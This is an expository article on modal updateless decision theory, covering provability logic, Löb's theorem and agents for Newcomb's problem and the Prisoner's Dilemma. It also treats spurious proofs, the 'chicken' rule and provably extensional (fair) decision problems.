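# Optimality theorems for modal updateless decision theory

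## Agents, worlds and decision problems written in provability logic

Modal updateless decision theory (modal UDT) is a decision procedure in which an agent searches for proofs that its actions lead to good outcomes, then takes the action with the best proven outcome. Vladimir Slepnev, Benja Fallenstein and others associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, developed it from 2011 on. It is one formal version of updateless decision theory, a family of proposals in which an agent follows the policy that would have been best to adopt before it learned anything about its situation. "Modal" refers to provability logic, a modal logic whose operator □ means "it is provable that". Agents and their surroundings are both formulas of this logic, so one can prove or refute claims such as "no decision procedure does better than this one".

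Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, ask for a precisely defined process that takes the description of a problem and identifies the best available decision. The process has to be well defined, but nobody needs to be able to run it. The obvious candidate is to calculate how much utility (a number measuring how good the result is) each available action would bring, and take the action with the most. This requires defining what would happen under each action, which is difficult because a deterministic agent in a deterministic world takes exactly one action, and the others never happen. A proof that one way of deciding is at least as good as every other therefore first needs a definition of agents and problems under which every agent gets one definite result on every problem.

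### Newcomb's problem as a program

The usual test case is Newcomb's problem. A predictor with an excellent record sets out an open box holding $1,000 and a sealed box. The sealed box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the player to take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the player would take both. Causal decision theory, which according to Soares and Fallenstein is the modern academic standard, evaluates an action only by what it causes. The predictor has already filled the boxes, so the theory recommends taking both, and its followers get $1,000.

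Slepnev, in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), wrote the story as a short program. With the variables renamed, it comes to this:

```
def U():
    sealed = 1000000 if A() == 1 else 0
    if A() == 1:
        return sealed
    return sealed + 1000
```

U is the world and A is the agent, which returns 1 for "the sealed box only" and 2 for "both boxes". U calls A twice, first to predict the choice and then to get the choice itself. Both calls run the same code, so the prediction always matches the choice.

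Suppose that A tried to compute the utility of its choice by running U. U would first run A, which would run U again, and so on, so no call would ever return. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) point out the same regress in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, for two programs that each try to simulate the other before moving in the Prisoner's Dilemma (a game in which each player gains by defecting, whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection).

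The way out is to let the world run the agent, while the agent only proves things about the world's source code. Here the proofs are easy. If A returns 1, the sealed box holds a million, so U returns a million. If A returns 2, the sealed box is empty, so U returns 1,000. Neither proof requires examining A's code. A can contain a description of U even though U contains A, because a program can refer to its own complete text. The standard technique for this is called quining.

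Slepnev also gives the agent a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether a given program ever stops. The agent can use it to find out whether any given statement has a proof, because a program that searches all possible proofs for a proof of that statement stops if and only if one exists. Barasz and colleagues idealise in the same way, and call the move from algorithms to logic a "bait-and-switch". They argue that the logical tools they use all have versions for proofs of limited length, so a program with a large enough limit behaves like the ideal agent. That is reasonable for their theorems, but it leaves open how large the limit would have to be in practice.

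### What PA can prove about its own proofs

Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard system of axioms for the natural numbers. Its language describes only numbers and operations on them, but logicians can code formulas, proofs and programs as numbers, which makes "there is a proof of ψ in PA" a statement about numbers. They abbreviate this statement as □ψ. For example, □(1+1=2) means that PA proves 1+1=2, and □□(1+1=2) means that PA proves □(1+1=2). Both are true sentences of arithmetic. The symbol ⊤ stands for a trivially true sentence and ⊥ for a contradiction, so □⊥ means that PA proves a contradiction, and ¬□⊥ means that PA is consistent.

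Gödel-Löb provability logic (GL) keeps the boxes, the connectives ("not", "and", "or", "if") and variables for whole sentences, but drops the numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* gives as axioms all propositional tautologies, □(p→q) → (□p→□q), and □(□p→p) → □p. The rules are to infer q from p and p→q, and □p from a theorem p. A typical theorem is □p → □□p, which means that if PA proves a sentence, PA also proves that the sentence is provable.

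Robert Solovay showed in 1976 that these few principles are enough, in that GL proves a formula exactly if PA proves every sentence obtained by replacing its variables with arithmetical sentences. One can therefore work out what GL proves by reasoning about provability in PA, so Fallenstein's *A primer on provability logic* (2014) advises readers not to bother memorising the axioms.

The list omits the principle □p → p, "what PA proves is true". Everyone who trusts PA believes it, but Martin Löb proved in 1955 that PA proves □ψ → ψ only when it already proves ψ. To prove this result, known as Löb's theorem, suppose that PA proves □ψ → ψ. Gödel's methods give a sentence b that is provably equivalent to □b → ψ, roughly "if I am provable, then ψ". If PA proves b, then it proves both □b → ψ and □b, and hence ψ. PA can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □b → □ψ. Together with the supposition,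 this gives □b → ψ, which is equivalent to b. So PA proves b, and therefore □b, and therefore ψ.

In 1952 Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence h equivalent to its own provability, h ↔ □h, is provable. PA proves □h → h, so by Löb's theorem it also proves h. The same argument applies to FairBot, a program that cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma exactly if PA proves that its opponent cooperates. When FairBot plays a copy of itself, "FairBot cooperates" is a sentence of Henkin's kind, so the two programs cooperate, even though mutual defection looks equally consistent. Barasz and colleagues credit this result to Slepnev. In a passage that MIRI's *New report* (2015) reprints, Patrick LaVictoire explains that the institute is attached to the theorem because it shows the basic form of self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the world it is reasoning about.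 Newcomb's problem has this form.

Substituting ⊥ for ψ in Löb's theorem gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The formula □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, so if PA proved its own consistency it would prove a contradiction. This also limits what PA can prove about simple agents. DefectBot is a program that always defects, and PA proves that it does. But PA does not prove "PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates", since such a proof would make PA inconsistent and PA cannot rule out its own inconsistency. PA+1, which is PA with the added axiom ¬□⊥, does prove it, and Barasz and colleagues call the distinction essential to their construction. An agent that reasons in PA can find proofs, but it can never establish in PA that no proof of a given statement exists.

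### Equations that refer to themselves

Agents and worlds that depend on each other lead to equations in which a sentence appears on both sides, as in h ↔ □h. In general, such an equation may have no solution, as with p ↔ ¬p, or be solved by every sentence, as with p ↔ p.

The fixed-point theorem, which Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin proved independently in 1975, guarantees solutions to a large class of self-referential equations. If p occurs only inside boxes in a formula φ(p), then there is a formula ψ, without p, such that GL proves ψ ↔ φ(ψ), and any two such formulas are provably equivalent. For example, the equation p ↔ ¬□p describes Gödel's sentence, "I am not provable". Its solution is ¬□⊥, a sentence without self-reference which states that PA is consistent.

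The theorem also holds when φ contains other variables as parameters, and those that occur only inside boxes in φ also occur only inside boxes in ψ. One can solve several equations together by solving the first for its variable while treating the rest as parameters, substituting the solution into the second, and continuing until no variable is left. A comment under Fallenstein's primer gives the induction. Barasz and colleagues show that uniqueness also extends to arithmetic, so if two arithmetic sentences provably satisfy the same equation, PA proves them equivalent, however differently they are written. One can therefore find out what a program with a provability oracle will do by reading the equation off its code and solving it in GL, without considering the programming language or how proofs are coded as numbers.

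### The four definitions

Every definition uses a list of formulas for which GL proves that exactly one is true. A closed formula, such as □⊥, has no variables and is either true or false of the natural numbers.

An agent with m actions is a list of closed formulas A₁, …, Aₘ such that provably exactly one is true. Aᵢ means that the agent takes action i. For example, the pair □⊥, ¬□⊥ is an agent with two actions. It takes the second because PA is consistent, but PA cannot prove that the agent does so.

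A world is a list of closed formulas U₁, …, Uₙ of which provably exactly one is true, where Uⱼ means that the outcome is the j-th best. Outcomes that are equally good share a formula. Only the ranking of the outcomes matters, not their dollar amounts.

A decision problem is a world with a slot for an agent. It is written as a list of formulas P₁(a), …, Pₙ(a), where a stands for the variables a₁, …, aₘ. A decision theory is an agent with a slot for a world, written as a list T₁(u), …, Tₘ(u), where u stands for u₁, …, uₙ. In both cases, GL must prove that exactly one formula on the list holds, whatever goes into the slot. A decision theory must also be fully modalized, which means that its variables occur only inside boxes.

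Newcomb's problem needs only two formulas, P₁(a) = a₁ for the million-dollar outcome and P₂(a) = ¬a₁ for the thousand-dollar outcome, where a₁ means that the agent takes only the sealed box. The traditional story has two more payoffs, $1,001,000 for a player who takes both boxes against the prediction and nothing for one who takes only the sealed box and finds it empty. These could be added, but both would have the formula a₁ ∧ ¬a₁, which is never true. The dispute over whether to take the extra thousand concerns cases that this version of the problem excludes by construction.

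The definitions grew out of *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* (cousin_it, 2017; the name is Slepnev's pseudonym), which reformulates the halting-oracle agent in modal logic. Fallenstein proposed them in a comment there, except that the formulas of a decision theory could also mention the agent's own actions, again inside boxes. This is convenient but adds no power, because the fixed-point theorem lets one solve for the actions with u as a parameter, leaving a fully modalized list in u alone.

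The extra condition on decision theories reflects an asymmetry in the program. U can run A, so a decision problem may use a₁ outside any box. A cannot run U and can only use what PA proves about it, so a decision theory may use u₁ only inside a box. Without this condition, a decision theory could include the rule "choose action 1 exactly if the best outcome does not come about", T₁(u) = ¬u₁. In Newcomb's problem this rule gives A₁ ↔ ¬A₁, which no agent satisfies. The opposite rule, T₁(u) = u₁, gives A₁ ↔ A₁, which every agent satisfies. Both are logical counterparts of the program that calls itself forever. Barasz and colleagues raise the same objection to an earlier approach that looked directly for matching pairs of moves. In many interesting cases there are several matches or none, so the approach is not an algorithm.

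Under this condition, any theory T can be applied to any problem P. Substituting P into T gives T(P(a)), where the variables a₁, …, aₘ occur only inside the boxes of T, even if P itself has no boxes. Although the agent and the world depend on each other, this is enough to ensure that the equations Aᵢ ↔ Tᵢ(P(A)) have a solution, unique up to provable equivalence. The solution is the agent that T produces when it faces P, and substituting it into the problem gives the outcome Uⱼ = Pⱼ(A). GL proves that exactly one Aᵢ and exactly one Uⱼ is true, and GL proves only truths, so the pairing has one action and one outcome. T's performance on P is therefore well defined and can be compared with that of a rival theory T′.

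One toy decision theory is defined by T₁(u) = □u₁ and T₂(u) = ¬□u₁. It takes action 1 if PA proves that the best outcome will come about, and otherwise takes action 2. This is a strange way to decide because it does not depend on what each action leads to, whereas modal UDT searches for proofs that link an action to an outcome. On Newcomb's problem the equation is A₁ ↔ □A₁. This is Henkin's sentence, so A₁ is provable, and the agent takes the sealed box and gets the million. If the payoffs are reversed, so that action 2 wins and P₁(a) = ¬a₁, the equation becomes A₁ ↔ □¬A₁. cousin_it uses Löb's theorem to show that its solution is □⊥. Since PA is consistent, A₁ is false, and the agent takes action 2 and again gets the best outcome.

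The definition of a decision problem allows the outcome to depend on what PA can prove about the agent, since the problem may contain formulas such as □a₁. Two agents that take the same action can therefore get different outcomes, unless the problem also satisfies a fairness condition.

### Evaluating formulas level by level

Solving such equations by finding the right application of Löb's theorem is tedious and error-prone. Most of the later proofs rely instead on a mechanical method for solving the equations.

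Each closed formula has a truth value at every level 0, 1, 2, and so on. At every level ⊥ is false, ⊤ is true, and the connectives work as usual. The formula □ψ is true at level n exactly when ψ is true at all levels lower than n. There are no levels below 0, so every formula of the form □ψ is true at level 0, as if PA proved everything. As the level increases, the truth value of a closed formula eventually stops changing, and this final value is its truth value as a statement about the natural numbers.

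The formula □⊥ is true at level 0, as is every boxed formula. It is false at every higher level, because there it requires ⊥ to be true at level 0. So □⊥ settles on false, which is correct because PA proves no contradiction. Its negation ¬□⊥ has the opposite values and settles on true. The formula □□⊥ is true at level 0 and also at level 1, because □⊥ is true at level 0, the only lower level. It is false from level 2 on, because □⊥ is false at level 1. So □□⊥ also settles on false, which is correct because PA does not prove its own inconsistency.

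| Formula | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| □⊥ | true | false | false | false |
| ¬□⊥ | false | true | true | true |
| □□⊥ | true | true | false | false |
| □¬□⊥ | true | false | false | false |

The last row of the table equals the first, so PA proves its own consistency only if it proves a contradiction. This is another way to derive Gödel's second theorem.

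Every closed formula eventually settles on one truth value. Once □ψ is false at some level, it is false at every later level, because the level where ψ failed is below those too. Each box therefore changes value at most once, and a formula whose boxes nest d deep keeps the same value from level d on.

The justification for trusting a table of this kind about arithmetic begins with the semantics of GL. Like other modal logics, GL has a semantics of "possible worlds" (unrelated to the worlds of decision problems), in which □ψ is true at a point if ψ is true at all points accessible from it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Krister Segerberg showed in 1971 that GL proves exactly the formulas that are true at every point of every finite tree. The value of a closed formula, one with no variables, depends only on the point's height, which is the number of steps in the longest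 path leading on from that point. A single sequence of levels can therefore replace all the trees, and GL proves a closed formula exactly if it is true at every level.

The value that φ settles on is its actual truth value. Let □ⁿ⊥ be ⊥ with n boxes in front, which is true at the levels below n and false from n on. If φ is true from level n on, then ¬□ⁿ⊥ → φ is true at every level, so GL proves it, and so does PA. Since PA proves only truths, both this implication and ¬□ⁿ⊥ are true, so φ is true. If φ settles on false, the same argument applies to ¬φ. It also follows that PA+n, which is PA with ¬□ⁿ⊥ as an extra axiom, proves every closed formula that is true from level n on.

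Levels also show why fully modalized equations have solutions. If A₁ occurs on the right-hand side only inside boxes, its value at level n depends only on values at lower levels, so one can fill in the row from left to right without circularity. For A₁ ↔ □¬A₁, level 0 gives true. At level 1, A₁ is false because ¬A₁ failed at level 0, and it stays false at all higher levels. The row is that of □⊥, as before. By contrast, the equation p ↔ ¬p fails at level 0, where the value of p would have to differ from itself. The method is mechanical enough that two members of the group around Barasz and colleagues wrote a program to check the results of their paper.

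The toy theory succeeded on the previous two problems but fails on a third. Let P₁(a) = (a₁ ↔ ¬□⊥), so that action 1 brings the best outcome if PA is consistent and action 2 brings it otherwise. The equation is A₁ ↔ □(A₁ ↔ ¬□⊥). At level 0, the box makes A₁ true while ¬□⊥ is false, so A₁ ↔ ¬□⊥, the condition for the best outcome, is false. This makes A₁ false at every higher level, where ¬□⊥ is true, so the condition is false there too. The agent therefore takes action 2 and gets the worse outcome. Action 1 would have brought the best outcome because PA is consistent, but PA cannot prove its own consistency.

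## How modal updateless decision theory chooses an action

Unlike the toy decision theory, modal UDT looks for a separate proof about each action. The idea predates the use of provability logic. Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), the origin of updateless decision theory (UDT), describes an AI that has its own source code and a string of bits containing all its memories and sensory data, and must choose an output string. Dai left the mathematical reasoning to an unspecified "mathematical intuition module". The wiki entry *ambient decision theory* describes a variant that replaces this module with first-order logic, and lists posts by Slepnev and Vladimir Nesov, who worked the variant out.

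One early version searched for proofs up to a fixed length. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev objects that this limit is a "magic constant" that nobody can derive from the world's program. The oracle removed the limit in 2011. Slepnev then moved the agent into modal logic in a post written as cousin_it. The post is now dated 2017, but readers were commenting on it by November 2014. Slepnev credits the underlying ideas to Eliezer Yudkowsky, Dai, Nesov and himself, and claims only the mathematical model as new.

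### The search and its formula

The model starts from the formula F(a, o) = □(a → o). An agent built on it takes action a if and only if PA proves that a leads to the good outcome o. If o is the same as a, the agent takes a. If o is ¬a, the equation becomes A ↔ □¬A, so the agent refrains from a and gets o. It fails to get o only when o is false whatever it does.

With more actions and outcomes, the agent runs a search. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, give it in this form:

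```
for each outcome j, from best to worst:
    for each action i, in a fixed order:
        if PA proves "A_i → U_j":
            take action i
take the default action
```

The version in cousin_it's post gives the same result. It first collects every provable implication from an action to an outcome, then takes the action paired with the best outcome, breaking ties by the order of the actions.

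To write the search as a formula, arrange the pairs (j, i) in the order in which the search reaches them: every action for the best outcome, then every action for the second best, and so on. The agent takes action i if, for some j, the pair (j, i) is the first whose implication PA proves:

Aᵢ ↔ ⋁ⱼ [ □(Aᵢ → Uⱼ) ∧ ⋀ ¬□(Aₖ → Uₗ) ]

The large ∨ ("or") runs over all outcomes j, and the large ∧ ("and") runs over all pairs (l, k) that come before (j, i). The formula for the default action has one more alternative, which is true if PA proves none of the implications. Either one pair is the first whose implication PA proves, or PA proves none, so exactly one of the formulas is true, and GL proves this. The agent's own actions appear on the right-hand side only inside boxes, so the fixed-point theorem eliminates them.

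For one yes-or-no action a and one yes-or-no outcome o, with "no" as the default, cousin_it simplifies the formula to

□(a → o) ∨ [ □(a → ¬o) ∧ ¬□(¬a → o) ]

The part in square brackets covers the second round of the search, after the agent has found no proof that either choice leads to o. The agent now looks for a proof that a choice leads to the worse outcome, and it checks a first because a comes first in the order. It therefore takes a if a provably leads to the worse outcome, even though this looks perverse.

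The tutorial *From halting oracles to modal logic* gives a mechanical way to construct such formulas. With two actions and two outcomes there are four implications, each of which PA may or may not prove, so there are sixteen patterns. The method runs the search on each pattern, keeps the patterns on which it returns action i, and joins them with "or". The resulting formula is long but correct, and an ordinary program can solve the equations. *A primer on provability logic* states that deciding provability in GL is PSPACE-complete, which suggests that running times in practice grow very quickly on large formulas, but the formulas in the examples below are tiny.

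If the search stops at Aᵢ → Uⱼ, the agent takes action i, and outcome j is guaranteed because PA has proved the implication and PA proves only truths. If PA is too weak to prove any of these implications, the agent takes the default action, which carries no such guarantee. Soares and Fallenstein expect this kind of problem in worlds that contain other agents searching for proofs about what UDT will do.

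### What "updateless" means here

An agent that updates revises its beliefs after an observation, then picks the best action given those beliefs. An updateless agent picks a policy, which lists what to do after each possible observation, and then follows the entry for whatever it observes. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Updateless decision theories*, notes that the two methods choose the same actions on ordinary problems but different actions on some problems like Newcomb's. One of these is counterfactual mugging, in which an agent does better on average if it is disposed to pay after losing a coin toss.

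A blackmail example by Soares and Fallenstein shows the difference most simply. A researcher who can predict what a wealthy trading program will do has written a computer virus. Once released, the virus will cost the researcher and the program at least $150 million each unless the program pays $100 million. The researcher releases it only when nearly certain that the program will pay. A program that takes the release as given will pay, because paying is cheaper than refusing, so the researcher releases the virus. If the program instead has a policy of refusing, the researcher predicts this and does not release the virus.

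The proof search finds this policy if it ranges over policies. Soares and Fallenstein consider a variant in which the researcher works from the program's original source code. They list the outcomes as 0, −100 and −150 (in millions) and the policies as "pay" and "refuse". The search first finds no proof that paying leads to 0, because a program that would pay gets blackmailed. It then finds a proof that refusing leads to 0, so the agent refuses.

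In the modal setting an agent receives no input, so it has nothing to update on. The writer of the decision problem defines the actions, which may be whole policies. With two possible observations and two possible acts after each, the agent has four actions, one for each policy. In cousin_it's post, the agent sets several true-or-false variables in a single choice, and each variable can be read as the act that follows one observation. In the worked example, the good outcome is a₁ ∧ ¬a₂. PA proves that the combination (true, false) brings it about, so the search succeeds in its first round. No other combination makes the outcome true, so by the guarantee above the agent must have chosen that one. The model can also include random events, as Abram Demski remarks under cousin_it's post, because the ranked outcomes can be expected values.

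The argument for choosing policies is that an agent that does so can always imitate one that updates, but not the reverse. Some philosophers reply that the two kinds of theory do not conflict. As *coherent care* describes their view, UDT answers a different question because it applies the standard of evidential decision theory (rate each option by what one would expect on learning that one had chosen it) to policies instead of single acts. The post rejects this reconciliation, arguing that an agent is a collection of related decisions that have to cohere. The dispute matters little to the modal theory, whose theorems compare procedures on a given list of actions, whatever the entries stand for.

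### Newcomb's problem, level by level

Newcomb's problem with only two payoffs is trivial for modal UDT. The best outcome is A₁ itself, where A₁ means taking only the sealed box ("one-boxing"). If one-boxing comes first in the order, the search begins with □(A₁ → A₁), which is true at every level, so the agent one-boxes.

The problem becomes more instructive with all four payoffs of the traditional story in the list. Write A₂ for taking both boxes ("two-boxing"). The outcomes, from best to worst, are then:

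- U₁, $1,001,000, which never comes about, so its formula is ⊥;
- U₂, $1,000,000, with the formula A₁;
- U₃, $1,000, with the formula A₂;
- U₄, nothing, again with the formula ⊥.

The search starts with $1,001,000, a payoff that nobody can get. The implication A₁ → ⊥ is another way of writing ¬A₁, so looking for a proof that one-boxing leads to this payoff amounts to looking for a proof that the agent does not one-box. The same holds for two-boxing. The search moves on to $1,000,000 and tests A₁ → A₁ only if both of these tests fail.

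At each level, the agent takes the action in the first row of the table that is true there.

| Test, in search order | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| □¬A₁ (then one-box) | true | false | false | false |
| □¬A₂ (then two-box) | true | true | false | false |
| □(A₁ → A₁) (then one-box) | true | true | true | true |
| Choice | one-box | two-box | one-box | one-box |

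At level 0 every boxed formula is true, so the agent one-boxes on the first test. At level 1, □¬A₁ is false because the agent one-boxed at level 0. It did not two-box there, so □¬A₂ is true and the agent two-boxes. At level 2 each action has occurred at some lower level, so both tests fail. The search moves on to the million, finds A₁ → A₁, and the agent one-boxes. Nothing changes after that, because once a boxed formula is false, it stays false. A₁ therefore stays true, and the agent takes the sealed box and gets the million.

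Because of the odd choice at level 1, A₂ is true there and nowhere else, so it is equivalent to ¬□⊥ ∧ □□⊥, the statement that PA is consistent but proves its own inconsistency. This statement is false, but PA cannot refute it, so PA cannot prove that the agent will one-box. PA+1 cannot prove it either, since it also covers level 1, but PA+2 can. When the impossible payoff was missing from the list, PA itself proved that the agent one-boxes. Including an outcome that no agent can reach therefore changes what PA can prove about this agent without changing what the agent does.

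If the search tries two-boxing before one-boxing, the row of choices becomes two-box, one-box, one-box, and so on, but the agent still gets the million. In general, if the top outcome is unreachable and there are m actions, the agent goes through them one by one at levels 0 to m−1, and the search for reachable outcomes starts at level m.

The same table solves the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy. From best to worst, the outcomes are defecting while the copy cooperates, mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and cooperating while the copy defects. The first and last are impossible because the copy always makes the same choice as the agent. With A₁ for cooperation and A₂ for defection, the four formulas are therefore ⊥, A₁, A₂ and ⊥, as in Newcomb's problem, and the agent cooperates. Soares and Fallenstein work through this game informally and arrive at the same choice. They warn that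 if PA could prove that the agent defects, it could also prove that cooperating brings the best payoff. The table shows that the agent cooperates at level 0, so PA cannot prove that it defects.

### Spurious proofs: five dollars or ten

An implication is true whenever its first part is false. If an agent will not take some action, then "if it takes this action, it gets nothing" is true, and so is "if it takes this action, it gets a fortune". PA can prove both implications if it can prove that the agent will not take the action. Such a proof, which uses no information about the action's effects, is called spurious.

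Spurious proofs can lead an agent to make a bad decision even in a simple problem. Suppose an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and keeps the one it takes. It takes the $5 if PA proves both that taking the $5 yields $5 and that taking the $10 yields nothing, and otherwise it takes the $10. This rule seems sensible because the agent takes the $5 only if PA proves that taking the $10 would be worse.

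Let *five* mean that the agent takes the $5, and *ten* that it takes the $10. PA easily proves that *five* yields $5. The agent always gets some money in this world, so "*ten* leads to nothing" is equivalent to ¬*ten*, and hence to *five*. The agent's equation is therefore *five* ↔ □*five*. This is Henkin's sentence again, so *five* is provable by Löb's theorem, and the agent takes the $5.

The agent has made no logical error. PA proves that if the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing, and this implication is true because the agent does not take the $10. But the agent refuses the $10 only because of that proof. Slepnev notes in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* that a decision based on a "silly" counterfactual can make the counterfactual true by making its first part false. Readers suggested using proof length to distinguish silly implications from serious ones. Slepnev answered that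 someone could alter the formal system to make some proofs longer than others, so any guarantee of good behaviour would depend on details of proof order that nobody knew how to handle formally.

### Playing chicken

The 2011 agent avoids the trap with an additional rule. It works in three steps:

1. If the formal system proves that the agent does not take some action, the agent takes that action at once.
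2. Otherwise, for each action, the agent looks for some amount of utility that the action provably yields. If it finds none for some action, it gives up.
3. It takes the action with the highest amount.

Slepnev calls the opening step "playing chicken with the universe". Nesov, who formulated the rule in April 2011, states it as "to avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". The agent never applies this seemingly reckless rule if the system proves only truths. If the system proved that the agent would not take some action, the agent would take an action that the system had ruled out, and the system would have proved a falsehood.

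Spurious proofs also disappear. Suppose the system proved that one-boxing yields $42. It also proves, from the code of the world alone, that one-boxing yields $1,000,000. Together, these results would imply that the agent does not one-box, which the system cannot prove. So the agent finds exactly one amount for each action, $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing, and it one-boxes.

Modal UDT has no chicken rule. In a comment on his own post, Slepnev wrote that he could not remember why they had needed it. Fallenstein pointed out that the 2011 agent looks for only one utility value per action, so without the rule it might stop at a spurious one. Modal UDT starts with the best outcome and checks each action for a proof that it leads to that outcome. If PA proves that the agent does not take some action, it also proves that the action leads to the best outcome, which counts in the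 action's favour. A spurious proof can make an action look too good, but it can no longer deter the agent from taking it.

Best-first search protects the agent in the same way as the explicit rule. If PA proves ¬Aᵢ for some action i, then it also proves Aᵢ → U₁, so the search succeeds in its first round, either with action i or with an earlier one. The agent takes the action the search finds, and since PA proves only truths, the agent gets the best outcome, U₁. So if the agent does not get U₁, PA does not prove ¬Aᵢ for any action i. In that case PA proves at most one outcome for each action, because proofs of two different outcomes would together prove that the agent does not take the action.

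The hidden rule is easy to see in the four-payoff version of Newcomb's problem. The outcome at the top of the list is impossible, so the first round of the search tests □¬A₁ and □¬A₂. If either test succeeds, the agent takes the action it has just proved it won't take, exactly as in the explicit chicken rule.

Soares and Fallenstein derive the protection from the consistency of PA, but consistency is not quite enough. If PA were consistent but proved its own inconsistency, as in level 1 of the table, it would prove that the agent does not two-box, and yet the agent would two-box. The argument therefore needs the stronger assumption that PA proves no falsehoods of this kind. After a reader caught the same slip in his 2011 proof, Slepnev changed "inconsistent" to "unsound".

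### Harmless spurious proofs

The protection has an exception for agents that get the best outcome. An earlier wording of cousin_it's post claimed that spurious implications are unprovable. Fallenstein corrected this with an example in which modal UDT chooses between $5 and $10 and tries the $10 first. PA proves that taking the $10 yields $10, so it proves that the agent takes the $10 and therefore does not take the $5. From this, PA proves that taking the $5 would yield $10. This last implication is spurious but harmless, because the agent gets $10.

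If the search tries the $5 first, the spurious proof disappears. The first test is then whether *five* leads to $10, which amounts to □¬*five*. The agent takes the $5 at level 0 and the $10 at every later level, so *five* is equivalent to □⊥. The agent still takes the $10, but PA cannot prove this, so it cannot prove anything spurious about the $5. Whether spurious proofs exist can thus depend on the arbitrary order of the actions. Fallenstein's corrected statement is that the agent gets the best outcome, or finds no spurious proofs, or both. Slepnev accepted the correction, and the claim in the post is now only that spurious implications never lead to a worse result than the agent could have had.

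The protection also depends on the agent searching for proofs about itself. Soares and Fallenstein apply the same search to a different program, which always returns "Low". Its possible actions High, Med and Low would bring the best, middle and worst of three outcomes. PA proves that this program does not return Med, so it also proves that if the program returns Med, the best outcome follows. If the search tries Med before High, it recommends Med. When the agent examines itself, a proof that it avoids Med would make it take Med, so the proof's conclusion would be false. The other program ignores the search, so the proof about it remains true. The search is therefore a way for an agent to choose its own action, not a general test of what another program should have done.

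Some form of the chicken rule may be unavoidable. Benson-Tilsen concludes in *UDT with known search order* that, for one class of simple agents in predictable worlds, acting against potential spurious proofs is the only way to guarantee optimal behaviour. Best-first search includes the rule automatically only because the list of outcomes is finite and has a best entry to start from. As a side effect of the rule, PA proves in the Newcomb table that if the agent two-boxes, then PA proves its own inconsistency. This doesn't matter when the payoffs are just boxes of money, but such an implication can mislead the agent in a world whose payoffs depend on what PA proves.

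If PA proves which outcome each action leads to, modal UDT gets the best outcome that any action offers. Either it gets the top outcome on the list, or the only implications it can find are the correct ones, and it chooses the action with the best outcome among them. cousin_it suggests that these are intuitively the "fair" deterministic problems, on which the method "obviously gives the right answer". That description combines two conditions, that the action determines the outcome and that PA can prove which outcome each action leads to. A problem can meet the first condition and still leave the agent without the proofs it needs.

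## Fair decision problems, and why no procedure is best on all of them

No decision theory does at least as well as every other theory on every decision problem, so this strongest form of optimality can be proved only for a restricted class of problems. drnickbone, a pseudonymous contributor to the forum LessWrong, gives an example in *Problematic Problems for TDT* (2012). TDT is timeless decision theory, an earlier proposal by Yudkowsky whose followers take only the sealed box in Newcomb's problem. In the example, the predictor leaves the sealed box empty if it detects that the player follows TDT, and otherwise puts $1,000,000 in it. A follower of TDT can therefore get at most the $1,000 in the open box.

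A reader of the post pointed out that the same trick can make any theory win. "Alphabetic decision theory" writes a description of each option and picks the option whose description comes first alphabetically. It beats every rival if the predictor pays its followers $1,000 and tortures everybody else for a year, but that doesn't make it a good way to make decisions.

Optimality claims are naturally restricted to fair problems, in which the outcome depends only on what the agent does, not on how it chose. A theory would then be optimal if, on every fair problem, it got at least as good an outcome as every other theory. drnickbone argued informally that no such theory exists, and Fallenstein turned the argument into a theorem of provability logic.

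### Same action, same outcome

A modal decision problem cannot discriminate against a theory by name. It contains the agent only as a list of formulas, and if GL proves two formulas equivalent, one can replace either with the other, even inside boxes, without changing the outcome. But a problem can still discriminate between agents by what PA proves about them. Take

P₁(a) = □a₁,  P₂(a) = ¬□a₁

which gives the best outcome to exactly those agents that PA can prove take action 1. The agent ⊤, ⊥ takes action 1, and PA proves that it does, so it gets the best outcome. The agent ¬□⊥, □⊥ also takes action 1, but PA cannot prove that it does, so this agent gets the worse outcome for the same action.

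Fallenstein uses these two formulas to show why the replacement rule does not make every problem fair. The rule applies only when GL proves the two formulas equivalent. Fairness requires an implication, that if two agents act alike then they get the same outcome, and this has to hold whether or not anyone can prove that they act alike. For the two agents above, the implication is

(⊤ ↔ ¬□⊥) → (□⊤ ↔ □¬□⊥)

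The left side simplifies to ¬□⊥, and the right side to □¬□⊥, because PA proves ⊤. The formula therefore means "if PA is consistent, then PA proves its own consistency". This is false, so GL does not prove it.

The definition of fairness in the modal setting makes this implication a requirement. A decision problem P is *provably extensional* if GL proves

(a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b))

Here a ↔ b means that aᵢ ↔ bᵢ holds for every action i, and P(a) ↔ P(b) means the same for every outcome.

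Because the definition requires GL to prove the implication, it is slightly stricter than ordinary fairness. Suppose P₁(a) = □□⊥ ∧ □a₁, and the agent gets the worse outcome whenever P₁(a) is false. Since □□⊥ is in fact false, every agent gets the worse outcome, so agents that take the same action always get the same outcome. But □□⊥ is true at level 1, where the agents (⊤, ⊥) and (¬□⊥, □⊥) take the same action and get different outcomes. GL proves only what holds at every level, so the problem is not provably extensional.

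A problem P passes if the variables a₁, …, aₘ occur only outside boxes, because the implication is then a propositional tautology, and GL proves all of those. This large class includes Newcomb's problem, with P₁(a) = a₁. The problem on which the toy decision theory failed, P₁(a) = (a₁ ↔ ¬□⊥), also belongs to it, since its box contains only ⊥.

### Every fair problem is a table

Up to provable equivalence, this class contains all the provably extensional problems. To see why, consider the constant agent that always takes action i, whose formulas are ⊤ in position i and ⊥ everywhere else. Any agent that takes action i agrees with it on every action, so if P is provably extensional, both get the same outcome.

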